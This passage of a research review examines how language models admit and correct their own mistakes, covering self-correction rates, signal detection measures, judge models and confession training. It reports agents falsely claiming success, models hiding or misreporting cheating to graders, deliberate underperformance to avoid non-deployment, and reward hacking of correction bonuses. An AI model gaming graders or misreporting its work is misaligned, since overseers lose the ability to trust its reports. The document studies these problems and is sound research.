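A model that fixed three wrong answers and left the rest alone would also gain three points, but its repair rate would be 10% and its damage rate zero. A user could accept all of its revisions without checking them, whereas 9 of the first model's 21 revisions would leave the user worse off.

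Real models differ just as much. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, had 11 models answer the same questions twice. Three of the models had almost exactly the same accuracy both times on a set of yes-or-no questions, for very different reasons:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 57.8% | 57.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
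| DeepSeek-67B | 69.8% | 69.8% | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.3% | 76.4% | 49.3% | 15.3% |

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* contains a more extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after it reviewed its answers. The paper's figures imply that it fixed 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 77% of its right ones, many of which were probably lucky guesses. This loss is easy to miss because the paper reports the abandoned right answers as a share of all questions, which is only 8.5%.

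Neither rate measures admission, since a model can fix an error without saying so or apologise without changing its answer. An evaluation should also report how often the model says it made a mistake when its answer was wrong, and how often it says so when its answer was right.

### Sensitivity and readiness to admit

A model may admit more errors because it has become better at recognising them or because it has become readier to concede. Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory. Applied to admissions, the theory assumes that each answer produces an internal score for how wrong it seems. Wrong answers score higher on average than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. The model says it made a mistake whenever the score passes a threshold.

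Let *H* be the share of wrong answers that the model says are wrong, and *F* the share of right answers that it says are wrong. Let *z*(*p*) be the point on a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that has a share *p* of the curve below it. So *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then:

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

readiness *r* = ½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity is the distance between the average scores of wrong and right answers, in standard deviations. It is 0 if the model admits errors equally often for wrong and right answers. Readiness is higher when the threshold is lower. Textbooks usually reverse the sign of readiness and call it the criterion.

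In an invented example, a model asked a neutral question admits to a mistake after 40% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. When the question is accusing, it admits to a mistake after 85% of its wrong answers and 60% of its right ones.

| Question (invented data) | *H* | *F* | Sensitivity | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 40% | 5% | −0.253 − (−1.645) ≈ 1.39 | −0.95 |
| Accusing | 85% | 60% | 1.036 − 0.253 ≈ 0.78 | 0.64 |

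The accusing question more than doubles the number of errors admitted, but the model's sensitivity to whether an answer is wrong falls by almost half. If 60 of 200 answers are wrong, the neutral question produces 24 true admissions and 7 false ones. The accusing question produces 51 true admissions and 84 false ones, so the share of admissions that are true falls from 77% to 38%.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026), a study of when models apply a user's preferences, uses a simpler rule. It treats a rise in both *H* and *F* as a sign of response bias, and a rise in *F* with a fall in *H* as a sign of lost sensitivity. This rule would miss the fall in sensitivity in the invented example, because both rates rise there.

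The fall could also be an artefact of the formula, which assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers are equally spread out. If the scores of wrong answers were about 1.5 times as spread out as those of right answers, lowering the threshold could produce both rows of the table without any change in the scores. Researchers can check this by measuring *H* and *F* at several thresholds, for example by asking the model how confident it is that it made an error. They can then calculate the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC does not depend on any single threshold, and it ranges from 0.5 for chance to 1 for perfect discrimination.

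Yang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show a similar pattern in real data. On yes-or-no questions, changing an answer amounts to admitting that the first one was wrong, so the formulas apply to the rates at which the model changes its answers. The paper reports these rates, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

| Second prompt | Wrong answers changed | Right answers changed | Sensitivity | Readiness |
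|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the question | 29.8% | 14.0% | 0.55 | −0.81 |
| Stresses confidence in correct answers | 8.9% | 3.9% | 0.42 | −1.55 |
| Encourages the model to find errors | 62.3% | 45.4% | 0.43 | 0.10 |

Llama changed between 9% and 62% of its wrong answers, depending on the prompt, but its sensitivity was low with every prompt. The prompts mainly affected how readily it changed its answers.

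*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) applied the theory to a model checking its own work. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. It rejected 2% of its right answers and 32% of its wrong ones. The researchers calculated a sensitivity of 1.67 and, on the scale used here, a readiness of −1.34. So Gemma could tell its right and wrong answers apart fairly well, but it usually judged both to be correct.

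The theory also assumes that a change in readiness does not affect sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this on language models and found it approximately true. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, although the change was statistically different from zero in 28 of 72 comparisons. The threshold depended on the prompt as well as the model, so a readiness score describes a model under one wording. The study also found that post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, made five of six model families give too much weight to a stated base rate. A user who tells a model that most of its answers have been wrong may therefore get more false admissions than that information justifies, though the study did not test this.

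### Detecting, locating and correcting an error

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* divides self-correction into detecting that a solution is wrong, locating the faulty step and producing a correct solution. Three models each attempted 500 school-level maths problems. For each wrong solution, the researcher asked the model whether it was correct, asked for a correction, and asked again with a hint about where the error was.

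| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Detected | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 17 (56.7%) | 5 (16.7%) | 8 (26.7%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 15 (10.1%) | 43 (29.1%) | 19 (12.8%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 137 (81.5%) | 45 (26.8%) | 26 (15.5%) |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more errors than it detected, which is possible because the two requests were separate. A model can solve a problem again and get it right without judging its first solution to be wrong.

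The detection figures are hard to interpret because the study tested only wrong solutions. GPT-3.5's 81.5% may reflect a readiness to report mistakes rather than an ability to tell wrong solutions from correct ones. Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, ran into the same problem with a collection in which 85% of the solutions were wrong. Judging solutions by whether a model found a mistake in them worked little better than calling every solution wrong.

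The paper concludes that the hints hurt every model, although DeepSeek corrected more errors with them. The models generated these hints themselves, so the hints may have pointed to the wrong step. The best model Tyen tested located the first mistake in only 52.9% of cases. Her results also suggest that accurate hints help. When a model received the location that human labellers had identified and rewrote the solution from there, it fixed more wrong answers than it spoiled correct ones.

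Kumaran and colleagues also found that detecting an error did little to predict whether Gemma could fix it. Gemma changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and only 27% of those it had endorsed, but about a third of the changed answers were right in both groups.

### Do stronger models have harder errors left?

The most accurate model in the table corrected the smallest share of its errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* argues that the errors left in strong models are deeper, citing as evidence that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were slips in calculation, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's.

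The difference comes from very few cases. If DeepSeek had corrected errors at the other two models' combined rate, it would have fixed about eight instead of five, and the confidence intervals for the three models overlap. The models also classified their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages don't fit a total of 30 errors, so they probably describe only some of them. Claude 3 Haiku's results also count against the explanation, because only 37% of its errors were calculation slips, yet it corrected a slightly larger share of its errors than GPT-3.5 did.

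Yang and colleagues' data allow a broader test, because they include a weaker and a stronger model from each of four families on three sets of questions. The stronger model had the higher repair rate in 7 of the 12 comparisons. On school maths, the subject of the original finding, the weaker model had the higher rate in three of the four families, while on general knowledge the stronger model did in three of the four.

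How easily a model can check an answer seems to matter as well. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested newer models on logical formulas for which they had to find values that make the whole formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. These repair rates follow from the paper's breakdown of results:

| Model | Accuracy on formulas before review | Repair rate, formulas | Repair rate, open reasoning questions |
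|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% | 50% | 15% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 58% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 74% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 68% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 9% |

On the formulas, stronger models generally repaired a larger share of their errors, although Gemini 3 Pro had very few to repair. On the open reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest repair rate of the five models. Its remaining errors may have been harder to fix, but the formula results show that this is not always true of stronger models. A low repair rate in a strong model may also mean that its errors are hard to check or that it is biased toward keeping its original answers.

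### What went wrong in earlier tests

In 2022 and 2023, several papers reported that models could improve their answers by criticising and revising them. According to Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona, most researchers shared this view at the time (*Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Communications of the ACM).

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published in late 2023, traced much of the improvement to the design of the tests. Some experiments used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it could never spoil a right answer and its damage rate was zero by design. GPT-3.5 initially answered 75.8% of a set of common-sense questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 89.7% with this help and fell to 38.1% after one round of review without it.

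In other experiments, the first prompt left out instructions that were then included in the request to revise. In one task, the model had to write a text using a given set of words. In the original study, revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When the 2023 researchers put the full instructions in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before revision and 75.1 after.

A third problem was comparing methods that used different numbers of responses. Several copies of a model debating maths problems reached 83.0% accuracy after nine responses, which was better than one copy answering once. But taking the most common of nine independent answers gave 88.2%.

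In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed this literature. They considered it unrealistic for tests to use the correct answers, and unfair for them to start from weak first answers. They found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves, except on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. This exception fits the later results on logical formulas. They identified detecting mistakes as the bottleneck and recommended that researchers measure it directly.

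Some of the negative results may also depend on whether the model could write a full reply after being challenged. In Lee's *Room to Reconsider* experiments, OLMo-2 7B never changed an answer when it had to choose an option immediately after the challenge. When it could write a full reply, it corrected 33.7% of its wrong answers but also abandoned some right ones.

### Why a filter needs to know which answers were right

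If review corrects some answers and makes others wrong, it would help to keep only the good revisions. Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that doing this is as hard as knowing which answers were right in the first place.

A revision is harmful if it abandons a right answer. A filter for harmful revisions must therefore separate right original answers from wrong ones among the answers the model revised. It may use the model's stated confidence, its internal state or anything else available at the time, but its accuracy is limited by those signals.

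Hu tested how well different signals show whether a model should revise its answer. Each model saw a summary of how several peers had answered a multiple-choice question, chosen to disagree with the model's own answer. Across six model families, the best available signal identified the model's right answers with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.89. One filter caught about 95% of harmful revisions but also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier that read the models' written reasons for revising did no better than chance. Steering the models' internal states changed how often they revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions mostly rose and fell together.

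Hu counts every revision of a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. This simplification is harmless for admissions, because an admission is true whenever the earlier answer was wrong, whether or not the model can correct it. The argument therefore fits admissions even better than revisions. Filtering out false admissions would require knowing which answers were right.

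The limit applies to the information the system already has. Hu acknowledges that a model may get past it by solving the problem again from scratch or by consulting an outside source. The measured figures also come mostly from small models and multiple-choice questions, and a better signal could raise them.

### Planted and natural errors

The blind spot score depends on planted errors. A researcher can place these under any label, but they are often easier to notice than a model's own errors.

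Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma check wrong answers that it had not produced. Its sensitivity was 2.57 for plausible wrong answers and 5.08 for unrelated ones, compared with 1.67 for its own answers. It was also more inclined to reject these answers than its own. One reason is probably that a model's own wrong answer is the one it rated most likely when it answered, so it tends to accept that answer when checking it.

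Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* that even realistic planted errors are a poor substitute for natural ones. They planted errors in solutions to multiplication problems and sudokus, and trained three small models to write "Ah! I made a mistake" after them. They then tested the models on natural errors made by versions of the same models trained only on correct solutions.

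| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

In multiplication, the method for planting errors could exactly reproduce at least 95% of a sample of natural errors. The models' training data therefore probably contained similar mistakes, but in places where the models would not naturally have made them. The researchers conclude that the context of an error matters as much as its form. Qwen sometimes repeated a multiplication error even when it recognised it, and it corrected only 40% of the natural errors.

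A test of whether a model admits its mistakes should therefore use errors the model made itself. Researchers can still vary whether an error is labeled as the model's or the user's by copying it, word for word, into a user's message.

### Judge models and transcript checks

Researchers also need to decide whether an agent's claim was true and whether its reply admits an error. They often use a judge model for both, but it is much better at recognizing admissions. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes* used a judge model to decide whether a reply took back an answer, and the model's labels matched those of human readers in 77 of 80 cases.

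Judging whether an agent did its job is harder. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations in which agents could change bookings and orders. When a judge model assessed the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with a check of the final database in only 56.2% of conversations. Among the conversations that human annotators had labelled, the agent made a change that the rules forbade in 11, and the judge passed at least 10 of those.

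A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the log contained one. It relied on the benchmark's list of which tasks call for a change, which a real company usually doesn't have. A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11. When given the company's rules, this judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly, so much of its improvement may have come from a lower threshold for failing a conversation.

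In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether five judge models could distinguish real successes from an agent's false reports of success, using conversations from the same benchmark. No combination of judge and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65. One reason judges miss failures is that they gave higher completion scores to conversations containing confident phrases such as "successfully", whether or not the agent had succeeded. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83, though it had the benefit of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark.

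Judge models are more reliable when the question is narrow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judge models with human labels for coding agents. The judges agreed strongly with the labels on questions such as which files an agent had read, but struggled to decide whether it had followed its instructions throughout a long log. It is therefore best to use software to establish what happened and a judge model to interpret what the agent said about it, as OverclaimBench does.

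### An experiment on agents' own reports

One experiment could test both common claims, that agents justify their errors and that negative questions push them toward negative answers. It would vary whether the agent's report is right, how the user words the question, who the report is attributed to and how the agent has to answer.

An agent would first complete many coding tasks like the shop's discount rule and end each with one specific claim. Tests that the agent cannot see would determine whether the claim was true. The researchers would select 300 true reports and 300 false ones, then ask about each in a separate copy of the conversation, so that no question could influence the next. Four wordings would change a little at a time:

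| Question | Word that calls the report wrong | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Is the report correct? | No | Starting point |
| Is the report wrong? | Yes | Preference for "Yes" or "No" |
| Am I right that the report is wrong? | Yes | Effect of the user's opinion |
| Am I right that the report is not correct? | Yes | Effect of "not" |

The same report would appear in the agent's own message in half of the conversations and in a user's message in the other half. If the agent rejected the report in a user's message, that would show it could detect the error, though it would not count as an admission. The agent would either answer with one word or explain its reasoning first. Lee's study of the three exam answers compared forced-choice and open questions on identical texts and found that the format affected how competent a model appeared.

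These choices give 16 conversations per report, or 9,600 in total. Measuring sensitivity precisely takes many reports. With 100 true and 100 false reports, the invented fall in sensitivity from 1.39 to 0.78 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 1.2, assuming independent samples. With 300 of each, the interval would run from about 0.25 to 0.97.

Software would score the one-word answers. A judge model would sort the longer replies into admissions, defences and replies that do neither, and people would check a sample. The agent would then have to point to the faulty line and repair it, which would give separate scores for location and correction. The main results could mean the following:

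| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The agent calls more reports wrong when asked "Is the report correct?" than when asked "Is the report wrong?" | It favours "No" or denies whatever the question names |
| The user's opinion raises true and false admissions, and sensitivity stays the same | The agent concedes more readily but recognises errors no better |
| "Not correct" draws more "No" answers than "wrong" | Negation pushes the agent toward "No", or the agent overlooks "not" |
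| Sensitivity is higher when the report is in the user's message | The agent can detect errors that it misses in its own text |
| The agent rejects more reports in the user's message, right and wrong alike | It is harsher on other people's text but no better at checking it |
| The wordings differ less when the agent reasons first | The one-word format causes part of the bias |
| Sensitivity is near zero in every condition | The agent lacks the information it needs or cannot use it, so rewording the question is unlikely to help |

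The most important figure for testing the claim that agents justify their errors is how often an agent defends a false report compared with a true one. If it defends both equally often, it may be unable to tell them apart. Ignorance cannot explain the defence if the agent defends a false report when it is presented as its own but rejects the same text in a user's message, and shows no such difference with true reports.

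## How training, outside checks and prompts can improve admission

Training can reward an agent for reporting errors it knows about and would otherwise leave out. This reward cannot help when the agent has not noticed an error, because the agent first needs new information, such as a failed test.

### A separate report and a reward for honesty

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A single score usually covers correctness, helpfulness, style and safety together, so an answer that admits a failure may score lower than one that hides it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive to hide failures. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, called a confession, when a system message after the answer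 requests one. In the confession, the model lists every explicit or implied instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty, and this score never affected the score for the answer. A model that cheated on a task and then admitted it kept any reward from cheating and earned more for the confession. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers used this procedure 25% of the time during training.

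In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, but some of these counts were wrong. In its confession, it marked the word-count instruction as not followed.

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved in 40% of them, for instance, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misbehaviour. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the study, the model confessed at least half the time when it misbehaved in 11 of the 12 tests. The article also gives the results of five tests for hallucination, in which a model makes up facts:

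| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

These figures leave out about 5% of cases. In the rest, the model confessed to 93% of its hallucinations, but it also confessed in 21% of the cases where it had not hallucinated. About 78% of its confessions were true. These rates give a sensitivity of about 2.3 and a readiness of about 0.3. The positive readiness means that the model leaned toward confessing, whereas Gemma usually judged its own trivia answers to be correct.

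OpenAI found that when a model failed to confess, it was almost always because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Rewarding honesty cannot fix this. For example, if the shop's agent misreads `total > 100` as including orders of exactly $100, it would honestly report in its confession that it had followed the discount rule.

### When hiding an error pays better

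A model that learns to trick the grader of its answers might also learn to trick the grader of its confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that this is less likely because the truth is easier to support. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, so trying to trick it earns more reward on average. In the confession, a false denial might also succeed half the time, but the model could instead show exactly how it cheated. If the grader accepts that account more than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average.

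OpenAI tested this on the word-counting task with a grader that counted badly. During training, the model got better at tricking the grader with false labels, yet its confessions became more accurate. By the end, it confessed to nearly all its failures on the task.

In the online discussion of the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues, one reader described a case in which a model would be more likely to succeed by hiding its tampering than by admitting it. The tampering is so subtle that the grader has a 0.1% chance of noticing it, but a 5% chance of misunderstanding an honest explanation and marking it down. The model would do best to confess only to a few minor faults.

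The OpenAI team replied that it was exploring ways to give the grader more computing time than the model, and was adding a heavy penalty for failing to report any tampering. In this example, if an accepted confession earns one point and a rejected one earns nothing, the penalty would have to exceed 49 points. Another reader thought the approach had rediscovered an older problem, eliciting latent knowledge, in which a model learns to report what a human checker would believe instead of what the model itself knows.

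Later experiments also suggest that honesty depends on how often the grader accepts the model's evidence. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model on logic problems with two possible verdicts. The model could support one verdict with a proof that a program checked, but nobody could check the other verdict. Honesty usually collapsed when the model's proofs passed too rarely for the reward on offer, unless training raised the pass rate in time.

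The order of training also mattered. When Bottman and Oblomkov began with a generous reward and then cut it, the model stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. When they used the lower reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and was at most 47% after 160 training steps. In an easier set of problems, a probe could still detect the truth from the model's internal state after its honesty had collapsed, so the model still had the information.

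It is also unclear how much of the improvement from confession training comes from greater honesty. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. When the model had misbehaved, the biggest change was that it more often stated a failure outright instead of saying it was unsure. This could reflect more careful checking rather than greater honesty. A clearer test would start with a model that denies misbehaviour it demonstrably knows about.

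Confessions seemed to get worse in one test, where the model was told it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit.

Barak and colleagues also acknowledge that a confession may miss problems that developers did not think to ask about, while the model's private reasoning might reveal them. In many of their tests of whether something such as a hint had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse when it read the confession than when it read the private reasoning.

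OpenAI trained the confession into the same model weights that produce the answer. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a small add-on to report honestly. The add-on stays off while the model does its main task, so training it cannot change how the model does that task.

### Practising on simple factual errors

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether a model that learns to admit factual errors will also admit more serious things. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations, two for each of 385 school-level questions. The model answered the question correctly in one conversation and incorrectly in the other. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly.

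The researchers then gave the model longer tasks with a hidden objective. In one, it was told to book visitors only on American Airlines, even though its flights were far more expensive, and to keep this instruction secret. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden objective when asked directly. Afterwards it nearly always admitted to one, and it falsely claimed to have one in at most 1% of cases. When questioned further, it revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

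The habit carried over to reporting a secret instruction, but not to admitting ordinary mistakes. The instruction was in the model's input, so the model only had to report it. It did so whether or not it had followed the instruction, and the training did not make it less likely to follow it. The trained model also followed system instructions less often when they conflicted with the user's, 61% of the time instead of 72%. This probably made it easier to get the model to reveal the secret, although the researchers doubt it was the main cause.

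The carry-over depended on the model learning to make the errors itself. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions, with the wrong answers supplied as text, it revealed no details of its secret instructions. They suggest that learning to give wrong answers first made the model less truthful, so the training in admission had something to correct. A model trained only to give the wrong answers judged its own answers correctly 72% of the time, down from 99%.

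The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In another experiment, the researchers chose expert questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training it to admit that those answers were wrong removed most of the carry-over, while training it to call them right restored much of it. So labelling errors that a model doesn't recognise and training it to admit them may not teach it to be honest, because those admissions contradict what it believes.

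*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) reports much less carry-over. The researchers trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied, using examples such as false denials of an ability and agreement with a user's false opinion. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in the training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training.

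Some of these models may have had nothing to report. In one set of tests, a star marked a wrong option, and the model chose that option but gave other reasons. It may have had no access to the star's influence on its choice, whereas GPT-4.1 could read the secret flight instruction. The labels were also unreliable, since about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information.

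### Rewarding the second attempt

Before the work on confessions, researchers had used reinforcement learning to teach models to correct their answers. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had a model attempt each problem twice. Between attempts, they told it that its solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any error. Without this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 52.6% of a set of maths problems on the first attempt but only 41.4% on the second.

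Rewarding a model for a correct second attempt does not necessarily teach it to correct mistakes. The model can earn the reward by learning to find and fix mistakes, or by learning to solve the training problems on the first attempt and then repeating the answer. Both strategies earn full reward on problems the model has practised, so the reward does not favour learning to correct. When Kumar and colleagues trained a model this way, both attempts improved, but the gain from the first to the second did not grow, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

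They changed the training in two ways. In a first stage, they rewarded good second attempts but penalised the model if its first attempts moved away from what it would originally have written. This kept mistakes available for it to practise on. In a second stage, they rewarded both attempts and added a bonus for progress:

reward for the second attempt = *r*₂ + α × (*r*₂ − *r*₁)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 2, the rewards for the second attempt would be:

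| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | −2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The next table shows results for maths with Gemini 1.5 Flash and programming with Gemini 1.0 Pro. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
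|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Maths, after training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, after training | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

In maths, the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. Changes from right to wrong fell by 14.4 percentage points, while changes from wrong to right rose by only 1.2. In programming, it fixed almost twice as many wrong answers as before. The bonus and the first training stage both helped. In maths, the gain between attempts was 4.4 points with both, 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

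The bonus could also encourage a model to make mistakes on purpose. With α = 2, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns three points, while two right attempts earn two. First-attempt accuracy did not collapse in Kumar and colleagues' experiments, but *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026) reports problems with a similar reward. In that study, the model wrote its answer and its correction in a single response. After about 200 training steps, it was exploiting the reward without getting better at correcting itself, and its overall reasoning got worse. A plain right-or-wrong reward had taught it almost no self-correction.

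Several later methods train a model to judge answers as well as improve them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a 2025 method called S²R, which separates verifying from correcting and trains them in two stages. The method in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) can alternate between rewarding a model for solving problems and rewarding it for correctly judging its own recent answers.

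*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained one model to find faults in mathematical proofs and added a check on its criticisms, which removed many invented faults. It then rewarded the proof-writing model for finding and fixing problems in a proof before finalising it.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that a model that grades its own work can raise its reward either by doing better work or by grading more leniently. Its measured reward can therefore rise while its performance falls.

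Training an agent to correct its mistakes better also doesn't guarantee that it will admit them, because it could learn to correct them silently. In the examples that Kumar and colleagues published, the second attempt is a corrected solution that doesn't mention the first. The prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* even instructed the model not to apologise or mention that it was correcting a mistake.

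### Which correction methods help, and what they cost

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven correction methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. Some methods relied on the model alone, some used tools such as web search, and others required extra training. The table shows the average change in accuracy across several models, in percentage points, for six of the methods that needed no training. Self-Refine and RCI have the model criticise and revise its answer, and CoVe has it ask and answer checking questions. Reflexion adds written reflections, and RARR looks up evidence before revising.

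| Test | Plain prompt | RCI | CoVe | Self-Refine | Reflexion, no tools | Reflexion, tools | RARR, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 80.8% | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.7 | −11.2 | +7.2 | +4.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | −3.7 | −1.4 | +1.1 | −16.1 | +2.3 | +0.6 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 18.6% | +1.4 | +18.9 | +22.1 | +0.7 | +8.3 | +18.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.5% | +0.5 | +5.8 | +5.3 | −18.8 | +3.4 | +2.5 |
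| AQUA (maths) | 61.2% | +5.9 | +9.9 | +8.2 | −12.9 | +7.0 | +5.6 |
| MATH (harder maths) | 75.1% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +6.7 | −10.1 | +6.2 | +7.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 72.7% | −5.3 | +4.3 | – | – | – | +4.6 |

Reflexion is the most direct test of what tools add. It beat the plain prompt on all six tests when it had tools, but scored at least 10 points below that prompt on five of them when it did not. The comparison probably exaggerates the value of tools in general, because Reflexion's designers built it to use them. CoVe had no tools but still gained an average of 6.3 points over the seven tests, the same as RARR.

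The largest gains, on GPQA, are doubtful. Its questions normally have four options, so guessing would score 25%, above the 18.6% that models got with the plain prompt. Something about that prompt or its scoring may have lowered the models' scores, and any method that gave them a second chance to answer could have fixed the problem.

Tie and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the tests and found that CoVe corrected 40.8% of wrong answers but made 7.5% of right ones wrong. RARR corrected 47.1% and made 4.5% wrong. At those rates, CoVe would lower accuracy if a model was already right more than about 84% of the time, and RARR would do so above about 91%.

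Correction usually took more tokens than a plain prompt. On a set of 150 maths problems, the plain prompt used an average of 791 tokens and one call to the model, and got 68.5% right. CoVe used 2,019 tokens and got 75.0%, while Reflexion with tools used 1,712 tokens and four calls and got 74.5%. RATT, a search-based method, was the most accurate at 78.7%, with 2,185 tokens and three calls. RARR is listed at 76.3% with only 533 tokens, but that token count is hard to explain, because RARR makes two calls and the plain prompt makes one. Reflexion without tools also beat the plain prompt here, at 72.8%, although it did much worse on MATH in the main results.

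The trained methods had mixed results. One lowered accuracy on school maths by 15.6 points, while another, SuperCorrect, raised it by 27.6 points. But Tie and colleagues compared four underlying models with a single baseline, so SuperCorrect's gain may partly come from using a model already specialised in mathematics. Models that already reason at length, such as DeepSeek-V3, gained little from further correction and took longer.

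### What a test adds that another request does not

Asking "Are you sure?" tells the user nothing if the agent concedes equally often whether it is right or wrong. Suppose instead that 20% of the agent's claims are wrong and the user runs a test that fails for 90% of wrong claims and 2% of right ones. After a failure, the chance that the claim is wrong is:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 0.92

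After a pass, it is about 2.5%. The test helps because its result depends on the code, not on what the agent has written about it. The test must also check the part that may be wrong, which the shop's tests with orders of $50 and $150 did not.

Logs similarly help check claims about what the agent did. They can show that the agent never opened a file or that a command failed, so software that extracts failure signals, and detectors that compare reports with transcripts, can find errors that the agent left out. But if nobody tested the code, a log cannot show that it is correct.

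Extra information also helps a model criticise its own work. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from the observation that a model cannot reliably criticise its solution from scratch but can find gaps in the logic when it also sees a reference solution. The researchers used the criticisms made with the reference to train the model to work without it.

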